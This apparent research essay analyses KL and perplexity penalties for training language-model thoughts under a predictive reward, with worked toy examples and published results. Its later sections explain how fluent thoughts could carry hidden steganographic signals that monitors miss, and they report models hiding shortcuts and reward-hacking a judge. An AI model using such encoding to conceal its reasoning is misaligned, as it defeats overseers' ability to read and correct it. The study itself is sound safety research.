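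Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the reward by 1.42 nats. A policy limited to the two English thoughts could get at most 0.80, only 0.22 above the reward at β = 0.5. The other 1.20 nats, about 85% of the loss, are available only through "gdnr key key", so a lower reward does not always mean worse reasoning.

The example assumes that the code contributes 2.0 nats, but the split might be different in real thoughts. One could find out by training without a penalty, having another model rewrite the thoughts in plain English, and measuring how much of the reward remains.

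### Training runs that miss the frontier

In practice, runs with different penalty weights follow different curves of reward against divergence, though they would all end on the same curve if training always reached the optimum. When Tang and colleagues compared weights from 0 to 0.1 on competition mathematics, runs with heavier penalties reached higher reward at the same divergence. Some of the divergence in the lightly penalised runs must therefore have come from changes that did not increase reward.

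Some of this waste is avoidable. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) plots reward against divergence during training. Under the standard method, the curve hooked back at the end because the divergence grew too large and then had to shrink. A method that spreads the reward over individual tokens achieved higher reward at almost every level of divergence.

A less noisy estimate of the KL divergence also helps. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, trained models to write text with a chosen sentiment. More of the models trained with their gradient estimator were on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other model had both higher reward and lower divergence.

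Most published results measure the loss in accuracy, not predictive reward, and the loss varies a lot. RLP lost less than a point with its very weak penalties. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing the KL penalty made little difference to Qwen3-1.7B under three rewards, and the direction of the change depended on the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a larger loss for a very small model. They trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with a rule that checked the answers. The penalty lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, but only from 72.9% to 72.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

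### Thoughts that shrink on long answers

The most relevant experiments are by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, a team led by Meta, because they used the predictive reward itself and tried to stop thoughts from getting shorter. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct on four datasets. MATH, with about 7,000 training problems, and DeepScaleR, with about 39,000, have short answers that software can check. Alpaca, which contains general instructions, and NuminaProof, which contains mathematical proofs, have about 50,000 examples each and mostly long answers.

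They compared six rewards. One is given for a correct answer, and the others use the probability of the reference answer, its log-probability, the per-token average of either, or JEPO's estimate from a group of thoughts. They also trained some models on the answers with ordinary supervised training and no thoughts.

Thoughts were clearly useful on short answers. When Llama always chose the most probable token, its accuracy on MATH rose from 17.1% to 43.3% with the log-probability reward and to 42.7% with the reward for correct answers. Supervised training without thoughts reached only 14.4%. The log-probability reward also gave the reference answers a perplexity of 2.2, compared with 13.9 for the correctness reward, because it heavily penalizes a model that is confident and wrong. But when the models sampled their answers at random, accuracy was lower with the log-probability reward (34.7%)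 than with the correctness reward (41.4%).

With log-probability rewards, thoughts on these short-answer datasets became shorter early in training and then recovered. Qwen's thoughts on DeepScaleR ended up longer than they began, at 533 tokens compared with 218. On long answers they never recovered:

| | Thought length, before and after (tokens) | Log-probability per answer token before training | With log-probability reward | With supervised training, no thoughts |
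|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 474 → 9 | −1.287 | −1.112 | −1.113 |
| Qwen, proofs | 226 → 5 | −1.184 | −1.017 | −1.017 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 134 → 14 | −1.349 | −0.940 | −0.938 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 84 → 17 | −1.397 | −0.890 | −0.891 |

These lengths include 5 tokens of formatting, which are present even when there is no thought. The models had in effect learned to skip the thought, and they predicted almost exactly as well as the models that never had one.

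To see why, the researchers sampled 1,000 thoughts from the untrained Llama model for each of 100 problems. Within each proof problem, longer thoughts tended to have a lower log-probability for the reference answer. This pattern disappears when the problems are pooled, but the pattern within problems is the relevant one because training compares thoughts for the same problem. On MATH, with the plain probability as the reward, the correlation between length and reward within problems was slightly positive, and thoughts did not shrink.

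### What happened when the researchers kept thoughts long

In further runs on long answers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues added a KL penalty and varied its weight. In others they added a charge for short thoughts instead:

$$R_{\text{length}}(z) = r \cdot \min(|z| - l_0,\; 0)$$

Here $|z|$ is the thought's length and $l_0$ is a threshold of 100, 150, 300 or 500 tokens. The length penalty is $r$ for each token a thought falls short of the threshold, and zero for thoughts above it. The researchers set $r$ so that this penalty roughly cancelled the reward that models had gained by shortening their thoughts in the first 40 steps.

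Both methods kept thoughts longer but lowered the log-probability of the reference answer, and these effects grew as the KL weight or length threshold increased. The pattern was similar for both models and both long-answer datasets.

A KL penalty keeps thoughts long in this setting because the reference model would very rarely stop after five tokens. A perplexity penalty summed over tokens would probably make thoughts shrink faster, because shorter thoughts would usually get a smaller total penalty.

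### Two readings of the loss

The penalty may have kept the models writing in their old way when they needed a new way of thinking about proofs. It's also possible that thoughts don't help much on these tasks and that the penalty preserved text that hurt performance.

The runs with the length penalty favour the second reading. That penalty applies only to length, so those models could write in any style, or even in code. If better thoughts had been easy to find, the models could have found them, yet their predictions also got worse. This result also counts against one explanation that Kwiatkowski and colleagues consider, that long thoughts just take longer to train, because the researchers would then have expected the length penalty to help.

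They also tested whether the models were just not used to a thought coming between the question and the answer. Before training, Llama predicted the reference proof better straight after the question than after one of its own thoughts. So they had the model write thoughts, then trained it to predict the answers that followed, without training the thoughts themselves. When they ran reinforcement learning from this warm-started model, thoughts still shrank but settled at around 100 to 200 tokens without a penalty. The predictions again only matched supervised training, so the thoughts brought no measurable benefit.

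But these runs may have been too short. Tang and colleagues trained JEPO on proofs for about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate, and it beat supervised training for Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They describe the thoughts as high-level outlines of the proof. A good outline could well help, and if models need a long time to learn to write one, a strong penalty could hinder that learning.

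But JEPO could have this lead even if the outlines contained no useful reasoning. JEPO trains the model to predict each answer after many different thoughts, and that variety could itself improve learning. Without the supervised part of the training, the predictions leveled off at a worse value, so rewarding the thoughts was not enough on its own to produce the result.

A longer version of the warm-start experiment could separate the two readings. Researchers would train the warm-started model for as long as Tang and colleagues did, using several KL weights, including zero, and applying the penalty only to the thought. They would compare each run with supervised training that used the same amount of compute, then replace each thought with one written about a different proof. If the unpenalised model beat supervised training but lost its lead after the swap, while the penalised models never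 gained a lead, that would show that the penalty had blocked useful change. If the swap made no difference in any run, that would show that the penalty had only preserved text that didn't help the model predict.

### When an anchor helps training

In the translation game, adding a fluency term improved the German translations by two to three points. A penalty cannot raise the highest reward that a policy could in principle reach, but training rarely reaches that maximum, so a penalty can help by making the search easier. Without the fluency term, Lee and colleagues' agents scored 24.51, compared with 30.73 for a model trained to translate French directly into German, so they had plenty of room to improve.

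The translation game also differs from the proof experiments in what the reader receives. The second agent gets all its information from the English message, so the message can't shrink to nothing, and a penalty that keeps it in ordinary English keeps it readable to that agent. In the experiments by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, the reader sees the question and can do without the thought, so a penalty that keeps thoughts close to their original form helps only if the original thoughts were useful.

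A KL penalty also helps when the reward is reliable only for ordinary text. Ackermann and colleagues repeated their GSM8K training with a small language model as the judge instead of the rule. The judge had the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5, but the policies learned to get undeserved high scores by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Without a penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's true accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. With a KL penalty, it rose to 55.5%. The smaller model reached 20.7% without the penalty and 24.2% with it, a difference within the variation between runs.

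Rewards based on the model's own confidence are even easier to exploit, because a model can become more certain without becoming more accurate. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tests four such rewards. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.005 slowed the rise in certainty and the loss of variety in models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

The predictive reward is harder to exploit because it comes from real text, so there is less reason to expect a penalty to improve the results.

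The quality of the reference model also matters. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Up RL* that arguments for dropping the KL penalty often concern models without any supervised training in reasoning. Their starting model could already write coherent thoughts, and they found that a penalty weight of 0.0001 made training more stable and preserved variety.

### Schedules and thresholds

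Researchers can also change the penalty weight β during training. If the reader is frozen, the schedule affects how training reaches the best policy but not which policy is best, since that depends only on the final β. If the reader keeps learning, the schedule can also change the result. A strong early penalty would give the reader little practice with "gdnr", so the shorthand would be less useful by the time the penalty weakened. A schedule that starts weak and tightens later could let the shorthand become established first.

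A threshold on the divergence penalizes the policy only for moving beyond a set allowance. In the detective story, an allowance of 0.28 nats leads to the same policy as β = 0.5, with a reward of 0.58, because both pick out the same point on the frontier. Unlike β, the allowance doesn't need retuning when the scale of the rewards changes. The hook in the training curves is a problem for anyone who stops training at the threshold, because a run may cross it early but would come back under it if training continued.

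An allowance that applies to the average over all contexts also lets the policy write coded thoughts in some of them. In a context like the one in the example, writing the coded thought every time uses 6.9 nats. With an average allowance of 0.28 nats, the policy could do this in 4% of contexts if it matched the reference model in all the others.

Putting the threshold on the text's probability could sacrifice less predictive gain. Suppose the penalty applied only to thoughts with a reference probability below 1%, and only to the shortfall. The generic and specific thoughts would then incur no penalty. The coded thought is ten times too improbable, so its penalty would be 2.3 nats, and at a weight of 1 its net value would be −0.3. The best policy would always write the specific thought and get a reward of 0.80, the most available in English. This is only a toy example, though. In real text,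 the policy might learn codes made of words that stay just above the threshold, and good English sometimes needs a rare word.

### Resetting the reference model

Another way to lose less predictive gain to the penalty is to periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. Liu and colleagues did this because the KL term may come to dominate the loss as the policy moves away from the reference, limiting further learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in eight stages on mathematics, programming, science questions and puzzles, and later on instructions as well. Scores on a programming benchmark dropped sharply when they extended the first stage without resetting the reference model, but kept improving when they reset it and continued with the same settings.

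Each reset also cleared the optimiser's memory of past updates, so this comparison can't show which of the two changes helped. Later stages also changed the data, the rewards and the length limit, so they are even weaker evidence about resets.

Ackermann and colleagues ran a more controlled test, in which models learned to summarise Reddit posts and a separate reward model compared their summaries with human-written ones. Resets raised the win rate of Pythia 1B, a small open model, from 62.2% to 78.1%. They also helped two of the three other models, but the largest Qwen model's win rate went from 82.5% to 82.0%. For Pythia 1B, weakening the penalty without resets did not match this result at any weight tested. The researchers argue that long training between resets moves the policy to regions where small changes barely affect the reward, and where the reward model is more accurate. That benefit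 may not carry over to a predictive reward, which involves no learned reward model whose errors the policy could exploit.

Resets have a serious drawback for legibility because they weaken the penalty towards the original model. Suppose each round of training reaches its optimum. The first round gives $\pi_1 \propto \pi_0 e^{R/\beta}$. The second uses $\pi_1$ as its reference and gives $\pi_2 \propto \pi_1 e^{R/\beta} \propto \pi_0 e^{2R/\beta}$. Ackermann and colleagues show that $i$ rounds give the same result as a single penalty towards the original model with weight $\beta/i$.

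In the detective story at β = 0.5, the coded thought would make up 2% of thoughts after the first round, 26% after the second, 81% after the third and 99.8% after the fifth. The training software would show little sign of this change in the fifth round, because the policy's divergence from its latest reference would be only 0.014 nats, while its divergence from the original English-writing model would be 6.9 nats. Anyone who resets the reference model and wants readable thoughts therefore needs to keep the original and continue measuring the policy's divergence from it.

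## Whether the penalty makes thoughts generic

A thought is generic if it would fit many other contexts about as well as its own. For example, "The culprit is about to be named" suits the end of almost any detective story and gives little information about who did it. Both penalties can lead to generic thoughts. A perplexity penalty lowers the reward for variety and unusual detail, so if its weight is high enough, the most predictable sentence becomes the best choice. Under a heavy KL penalty, the policy keeps writing what the reference model would have written, so training adds almost nothing specific to the context.

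### The safest sentence

In the three-thought example, the best policy under a perplexity penalty with λ = 1 always writes the generic thought, and its expected reward is 0.10 nats. The untrained reference model gets 0.31 nats because it writes the specific thought 30% of the time. Training has therefore made the thoughts less useful.

At its optimum, a policy trained with a KL penalty has an expected reward at least as high as the reference model's. The reference model's KL penalty is zero, so its penalised score equals its expected reward. The best policy's penalised score must be at least as high, and because the penalty is never negative, its expected reward must be at least as high too.

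With a perplexity penalty, the specific thought scores higher than the generic one only if its extra reward (0.7 nats) exceeds λ times its extra improbability (0.85 nats), so λ must be below 0.82. This assumes the specific thought has only one wording. Suppose it has 100 equally likely wordings, while the generic thought is a stock phrase with only one. Each specific wording then has a reference probability of 0.3% and outscores the generic thought only if λ is below 0.13. But the coded thought overtakes the generic one when λ falls below 0.29 and is still ahead of both at 0.13, so no value of λ selects the specific thought. The KL optimum is unaffected because it adds up the probabilities of the wordings. This case is extreme, since real generic thoughts also have many wordings, but it shows how lowering the weight of a perplexity penalty could shift the model directly from generic thoughts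 to coded ones.

### Why the most probable text is often dull

As λ grows, the best policy approaches the reference model's single most probable thought. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) showed that methods that search for the most probable continuation tended to produce text that was bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop, even with models that were good at predicting human text.

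A biased coin helps explain this. If it lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable series of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but a typical series has about 60. Similarly, text that always uses the most likely word leaves out the occasional surprises that carry most of the information. *MixCE* (2023) notes that human-like text has a high probability under a language model, but not too high. The difference between probable and typical text doesn't fully explain the loops, and researchers still disagreed about their cause in 2023. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) found that the share of repetitive words in the training data had a significant influence on them.

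These studies had no predictive reward to push the text towards useful detail, so they are a guide only to very heavy perplexity penalties. The 2019 remedy, nucleus sampling, is still relevant. It draws each token at random from the most likely tokens that together hold, say, 95% of the probability. This excludes improbable tokens without favouring the single most probable text. A perplexity penalty that applies only below a probability threshold would work similarly.

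### What a heavy KL penalty leaves behind

When β is large, the reward barely changes the reference model's probabilities, and the expected reward is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R] \approx \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[R] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(R)}{\beta}$$

In the example, the variance of the reward under the reference model is 0.11, so training at β = 5 raises the average reward by only about 0.02 nats. The share of specific thoughts rises from 30% to 33%. Most of the trained model's thoughts are generic only because most of the reference model's thoughts were.

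Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, prove a more general version of this. They measure a thought's dependence on its context by mutual information, which is how much the thought reveals about the context. If the policy stays close to the reference model in every context, as measured by KL divergence, its mutual information must also stay close to the reference model's. A strong KL penalty therefore preserves whatever dependence on context the reference model has, but doesn't necessarily add any. The guarantee weakens as the number of possible thoughts grows, so it is loose for real text.

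Removing the penalty does not make thoughts varied either. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that two standard training algorithms without a KL penalty eventually settle on a single choice in a simplified problem with a fixed set of choices. That choice could still be a specific thought, but the one printed example thought from RLP, which has no penalty, was mostly generic.

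### Posterior collapse and a free allowance

Researchers met a similar problem in variational autoencoders. These networks compress each piece of data into a code, which is a short list of numbers, and then rebuild the data from it. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, built one for sentences. For a sentence $s$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid s)}[\log p(s \mid z)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z \mid s) \,\|\, p(z))$$

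Here $q$ is the encoder's distribution over codes, and $p(z)$ is a fixed distribution called the prior. Replacing the code with a thought and the prior with the reference model turns this objective into the KL-penalised one at β = 1. The encoder's task is easier than a policy's, because the encoder receives the sentence that the code has to convey.

The decoder, which rebuilds the sentence, also receives the preceding words and can predict the next one fairly well without the code. In nearly all of the straightforward training runs, the encoder ended up giving every sentence the same distribution over codes, the prior. The KL term fell to zero and the code carried no information, a failure called posterior collapse.

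Bowman and colleagues got the model to use its code by gradually raising the weight of the KL term from zero and hiding some of the previous words from the decoder, but the KL term was still only 2 nats per sentence. When they hid all the previous words, it rose to 15. The autoencoder then predicted test sentences better than an equally restricted language model, with a loss of 125 nats per sentence against 135.

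A reader that sees the whole detective story is like the strong decoder, since it can guess the culprit without help. Markovian training, whose reader receives only the thought, is closer to the version with the words hidden. The parallel is imperfect because a collapsed code is pure noise, whereas a collapsed thought is one that the reference model would write, and it may well mention the gardener. *Improved Variational Neural Machine Translation by Promoting Mutual Information* (2019) studies a closer case, a translation model whose prior depends on the source sentence. Collapse is a problem there too, because the decoder can see the source directly.

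Kingma, Salimans and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow*, explain why training gets stuck. Early on, the decoder makes little use of the code, so the easiest improvement is to cut the KL term to zero. After that, the encoder receives mostly noise as its training signal. Their remedy, known as free bits, is to charge for KL divergence only above an allowance $a$. For each group of numbers in the code, they replace the KL term with

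$$\max(a,\; D_{\mathrm{KL}})$$

Cutting the divergence below $a$ has no benefit, so the encoder can use that much to carry information. Allowances from 0.125 to 2 nats per group improved results on a set of small photographs. Later work on text supports the idea. According to *On Posterior Collapse and Encoder Feature Dispersion in Sequence VAEs* (2019), gradually raising the weight is not enough on its own. *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (2023) cites evidence that combining this gradual increase with a KL threshold works best. *On the Importance of the Kullback-Leibler Divergence Term in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) instead presents a method that controls the size of the KL term directly and avoids collapse even with a strong decoder.

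For thoughts, an allowance of unpenalized divergence would allow some specific detail, but it would also allow coded thoughts. In the example, the specific thought has a reference probability of 0.299, so always writing it takes ln(1/0.299) = 1.21 nats of divergence. If the allowance were 1.21 nats, with a steep penalty on any divergence beyond it, the best policy would write the specific thought 70% of the time, the coded one 16% and the generic one 14%.

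### The swap test

To find out whether thoughts are specific, researchers can exchange them between contexts. The gain that a thought written for context $i$ brings to the target text of context $j$ is

$$G_{ij} = \log p(y_j \mid x_j, z_i) - \log p(y_j \mid x_j)$$

If $G_{ii}$ is well above $G_{ij}$, the thought predicts its own target better than another document's. The swap test keeps the target fixed and measures the reward lost when another context's thought replaces the right one, which is $G_{jj} - G_{ij}$. Averaged over all pairs, this loss equals the average of $G_{ii} - G_{ij}$.

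Suppose the culprit in another detective story is the doctor, and the policy behaves there as it does in the gardener's story. The generic thought is worth 0.1 nats in either story, so swapping it loses nothing. The specific thought is worth 0.8 nats in its own story. In the other story it lowers the reader's probability of the true name from 0.10 to 0.09, so it is worth about −0.1 and the swap loses 0.9. The coded thought is worth 2.0 in its own story and, we assume, −0.1 in the other, so the swap loses 2.1. Each policy's average loss depends on how often it writes each thought. At β = 1, for example, the KL optimum writes the specific thought 46.0% of the time and the coded one 0.5%, so it loses 0.460 × 0.9 + 0.005 × 2.1 = 0.42 nats on average.

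| Policy | Reward lost in the swap (nats) |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.27 |
| KL optimum, β = 5 | 0.30 |
| KL optimum, β = 1 | 0.42 |
| KL optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.61 |
| KL optimum, β = 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Perplexity optimum, λ = 1 | 0 |
| Perplexity optimum, λ = 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perplexity optimum, λ = 0.1 | 2.1 |

The swap test identifies the bland policy at λ = 1 and shows how little training adds at β = 5. The coded policies score highest, though, because a private code can be very specific, so the test does not measure legibility.

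Thoughts should be swapped between similar contexts. If a thought about a detective story replaced one about a cake recipe, almost any mention of the topic would count as specific. Researchers should also report how well the model predicts without any thought, because part of the loss from a swap may come from the wrong thought doing harm, as 0.1 of the 0.9 nats does here.

Wang and colleagues use a related test based on the thought's probability instead of the target's. They compute how probable each thought is under every context in a batch and check whether its own context makes it most probable. With 64 contexts, completely generic thoughts would pass about 1.6% of the time. The test requires no target text, but a thought that only copied the gardener's name from its context would pass without helping the prediction.

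Counting distinct words is easier but less informative, because a policy could use a wide vocabulary and still write the same vague plan for every story. A falling count can still be a warning, as when the fluency term shrank the vocabulary in the translation game.

### What experiments have found

No published study appears to have measured the specificity of thoughts at several values of β or λ under a predictive reward. Kwiatkowski and colleagues came closest by varying the KL weight, but they did not test whether the thoughts that the penalty kept long were related to the problem. A swap test on those thoughts would be easy to run.

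The best related evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who rewarded models for succeeding at tasks such as puzzles, mathematics and online shopping. They describe "template collapse", in which thoughts stay fluent and varied but stop depending on the input. Measuring entropy did not detect it, because a model can phrase one template in many ways. Across runs, their measures of dependence on the input correlated with task success at up to 0.39, while entropy correlated slightly negatively.

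They attribute this to weak rewards. When all attempts at a problem earn about the same reward, the reward has little effect on the update, but the KL and entropy terms affect it as much as ever. In one test on a box-pushing puzzle, they trained one model on the quarter of problems with the most varied rewards and another on the quarter with the least varied. The model trained on the most varied rewards succeeded 21.1% of the time and scored 0.95 on dependence on the input, compared with 11.0% and 0.73 for the other model.

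The experiment supports the claim about weak rewards, but the argument that the KL term makes thoughts generic is poor. Wang and colleagues call that term "input-agnostic", yet a reference model that sees the context pulls the policy towards different thoughts in different contexts. This fits their results better, since dependence on the input fell sharply in the baseline runs but held steady in runs with KL regularisation. Making the KL penalty stronger did little to raise it. An entropy bonus is a more plausible cause, because it rewards variety whether or not the context warrants it.

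Weak rewards could be common with a predictive reward, since many words on a web page are easy to predict with or without a thought. Skipping contexts where all thoughts get about the same reward might help. In the puzzle, a similar filter raised the success rate from 17% to 38% and the share of thoughts that the test matched to the right input from 54% to 84%.

A strong KL penalty can still limit a model's accuracy. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that a penalty weight of 0.04 delayed collapse in mathematics training but gave much lower accuracy than the paper's own method, which varies the prompts. The paper attributes the lower accuracy to the penalty keeping the policy too close to the base model. The comparison measured accuracy, so it doesn't show that the thoughts were generic.

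### Choosing a reference model that writes specific thoughts

The penalties favour generic thoughts in the example because the reference model does. Suppose a prompt asks the reference model to look for clues before guessing, and this changes its probabilities to 30% for the generic thought and 69.9% for the specific one. The coded thought stays at 0.1%, so the penalties still discourage it as much as before. The best policy under a perplexity penalty with λ = 1 now always writes the specific thought and earns a reward of 0.80 instead of 0.10. With a KL penalty at β = 5, the policy writes the specific thought 73% of the time.

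Training the reference model on similar text could have the same effect. Someone who wants thoughts about mathematical proofs could start from a model trained on many worked proofs with comments on the strategy, so that naming a particular lemma is no longer improbable. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion about KL penalties in general. If the base model is already capable, they preserve variety and help it generalise, though they reduce training accuracy somewhat. They can hinder learning if the base model is weak.

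A reference model that readily names clues will also name false ones, and the penalty does not distinguish true clues from false ones. The predictive reward has to do so, and it can only if β or λ is low enough for the reward to matter. The reference model's style can also carry over, as probably happened when AlexWortega's small autoencoder collapsed onto stock templates despite its KL penalty.

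## Whether fluent thoughts can still carry hidden signals

A thought can be fluent, true and specific to its context and still give the reader information that a person would miss. English has many ways to state the same clue, and the choice between them can carry information. A KL penalty penalizes such signals, but only very slightly at the weights most researchers use. A perplexity penalty may not penalize them at all.

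### The price of a hidden bit

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write "only the gardener had a key" and "the gardener alone had a key", but the policy always writes the first when some other fact about the story is true and the second when it is false. A reader that has learned this pattern can tell from the wording whether the fact is true, which is one bit of information, while a person who doesn't know the pattern learns only who had a key.

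Both versions have the same probability under the reference model, so choosing between them to send a signal doesn't change the perplexity penalty. The KL penalty also depends on the probability the policy assigned to the version it wrote. In each context, the policy assigns one version a probability of 1 and the reference model assigns it 0.5, so the divergence is ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

With twenty independent choices of this kind, a thought can carry 20 bits, enough to identify one item among about a million. The KL divergence is 13.9 nats, so the penalty lowers the reward by 1.39 nats at β = 0.1, the weight used in Markovian training.

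| β | Cost of 1 bit (nats of reward) | Cost of 20 bits (nats of reward) | Rise in the target's probability that pays for 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 13.9 | 25% to 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.069 | 1.39 | 25% to 26.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.0069 | 0.139 | 25% to 25.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.014 | 25% to 25.02% |

At the lowest of these weights, which Tang and colleagues use in JEPO, raising the true name's probability from 25% to 25.4% would add more reward than the penalty for all twenty bits would subtract.

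Weakening the signal doesn't reduce the divergence per nat of information conveyed. Suppose the policy writes the first version 60% of the time when the fact holds and 40% of the time when it doesn't. The divergence drops to 0.020 nats per choice, but if the fact holds in half of all contexts, the information conveyed also drops to 0.020 nats.

A large divergence is not evidence of a signal, though. A policy that always wrote the first version would also have a divergence of 0.693 nats, but its choice of version would convey nothing about the facts.

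### An upper limit on hidden information

The same reasoning gives a general limit. Let $f$ be a fact and let $x$ be the rest of the context. The policy's wording may depend on both. The reference model's wording depends only on $x$, either because it did not receive the fact or because it writes the same way regardless. Averaging the policy over the possible facts gives

$$\bar\pi(z \mid x) = \sum_f p(f \mid x)\, \pi(z \mid x, f)$$

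This is the distribution of thoughts that someone who didn't know the fact would observe. Multiplying and dividing by $\bar\pi$ inside the logarithm splits the expected divergence into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(z \mid x, f)}{\pi_0(z \mid x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(z \mid x, f)}{\bar\pi(z \mid x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\bar\pi(z \mid x)}{\pi_0(z \mid x)}\right]$$

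The first term on the right is the mutual information $I(f; z \mid x)$, the number of nats that the thought conveys about the fact. The second is the KL divergence of $\bar\pi$ from the reference model, which cannot be negative. Therefore

$$I(f; z \mid x) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_f\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\cdot \mid x, f) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019) used this inequality for a different purpose in *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*. They trained agents to move simulated bodies and navigate mazes, and hid information such as the goal from the reference model. The KL penalty then limited how much an agent's actions could depend on the goal, which encouraged the agent to learn habits, such as walking, that are useful whatever the goal is.

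Applied to thoughts, the inequality means that the measured divergence limits how much hidden information they can carry. If the divergence averages 6 nats per thought, then a thought can convey, on average, at most 6 nats (8.7 bits) about all such facts combined.

The amount of information the thought actually conveys may be much lower. Suppose the fact about the story holds in only 10% of contexts and the policy signals it as before. The divergence is still 0.693 nats, but the thought conveys only 0.325. The other 0.368 nats come from the policy writing the second version 90% of the time, while the reference model writes it half the time.

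The limit also applies only on average, so a policy could convey far more in a few contexts if it matched the reference model in the rest.

### Signals the reference model already sends

The inequality fails if the reference model's own wording depends on the fact. Suppose the reference model writes the first version 80% of the time when the fact holds and 20% of the time when it doesn't. A policy identical to the reference model has zero divergence from it, yet each choice conveys 0.19 nats about the fact. A reader that saw twenty such independent choices could tell with 99.8% accuracy whether the fact holds. A reader that keeps learning could pick up this pattern without any change to the policy.

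In this case, a KL penalty doesn't limit how much the information increases. If the policy switches to always writing the more likely version, the divergence rises from zero to 0.22 nats, but the information rises by 0.50 nats.

How often this happens in real text is an open question, though the associations shared by copies of one network make it more plausible.

### Why one bit can earn more than its price

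A thought comes from the context plus random draws, and in most of these methods the reader also receives the context. The thought therefore improves prediction of the target text only because the reader has limited computing power. With unlimited computing power, the reader could work out everything relevant from the context alone. This doesn't apply to Markovian training and natural language autoencoders, whose readers receive only the generated text.

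One bit can reduce a limited reader's loss by far more than 0.693 nats. Suppose a long proof uses one of two methods, and the reader can't tell which. The reader hedges at each of thirty steps and loses 0.1 nats each time. A bit that identified the method would reduce the total loss by 3 nats, which is more than the penalty for sending it even at β = 1, where the penalty is 0.693 nats.

A more capable reader could compute the whole proof's probability under each method and average the two. That average is at least half the probability the reader would give the proof if it knew the method, so not knowing this bit would lower the proof's log-probability by at most 0.693 nats. But an ordinary language model won't necessarily do this averaging as it reads.

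The inequality still holds in this example because it limits how many bits a thought conveys, not how useful each bit is. A KL penalty could therefore keep hidden signals short without removing the model's incentive to use them.

### What an observer of the text can detect

Hiding a message so that nobody notices it is called steganography. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000, expanded from a paper first presented in 1998) defines a measure of how secure such a method is. In its model, two prisoners want to plan an escape, and a warden reads their letters. She knows their method but not the secret key they share, and must decide whether a letter is ordinary text or contains a hidden message.

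Let $P_C$ be the distribution of ordinary letters and $P_S$ the distribution of letters with hidden messages. The method is ε-secure if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_C \,\|\, P_S) \le \varepsilon$$

and perfectly secure if ε is zero, since the warden can then do no better than guess. If she never accuses an innocent prisoner, and ε is in bits, she misses a hidden message with a probability of at least $2^{-\varepsilon}$. For ε = 0.1, that is 93%. More letters help her. If she tolerates some fixed rate of false accusations, then after 100 independent letters with a divergence of 0.1 bits each, her chance of missing the messages could fall to roughly $2^{-10}$, or 0.1%.

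The signal about the detective story is perfectly secure in this sense. If the fact holds in half of all contexts, the policy writes each version half the time overall, as the reference model does. A warden who compared only the frequencies of the two versions could not detect the signal, even from a million thoughts.

The KL penalty still registers 0.693 nats. Training software has the probability that the policy gave to each token in each context, and here it was 1 instead of 0.5. In the equation above, the warden's comparison depends only on $\bar\pi$ and the reference model, so the mutual information is invisible to her. The KL penalty includes both parts. (Cachin's divergence runs in the opposite order from the penalty, but both are zero when the distributions match.)

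The warden could find the pattern if she guessed which fact mattered, because she could then sort the thoughts by whether that fact held. The KL penalty doesn't require this guess. This gives developers, who have the model's probabilities, an advantage over outside auditors, who have only transcripts.

Cachin warns that the definition depends on an accurate model of ordinary text. If the model assumed that ordinary letters were strings of random bits, a perfectly encrypted message, which looks random, would count as perfectly secure, even though a real warden would not let prisoners exchange random bits. A KL penalty has the same weakness because it treats whatever the reference model writes as ordinary text.

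### Penalties on what a thought mentions

A KL penalty differs from a penalty on particular content. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which penalising the content of a model's reasoning reduced disclosure. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the model failed to mention 11.2% of the reward-earning shortcuts it took early in training and 36.4% of those it took at the end.

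A KL penalty discourages any departure from the reference model, whatever the subject, including leaving out something the reference model would have written. If the reference model would mention a shortcut 90% of the time, a policy that never mentioned it would have a divergence of at least 2.3 nats. At β = 0.001, however, 2.3 nats would lower the reward by only 0.0023. The penalty also gives little protection if the reference model itself would rarely mention the shortcut.

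Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) found in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* that penalizing the content of a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning can lead it to encode that reasoning, even with a KL penalty. The predictive reward contains no content penalty, so it gives a policy less reason to conceal anything, but it still rewards encoded thoughts that help prediction.

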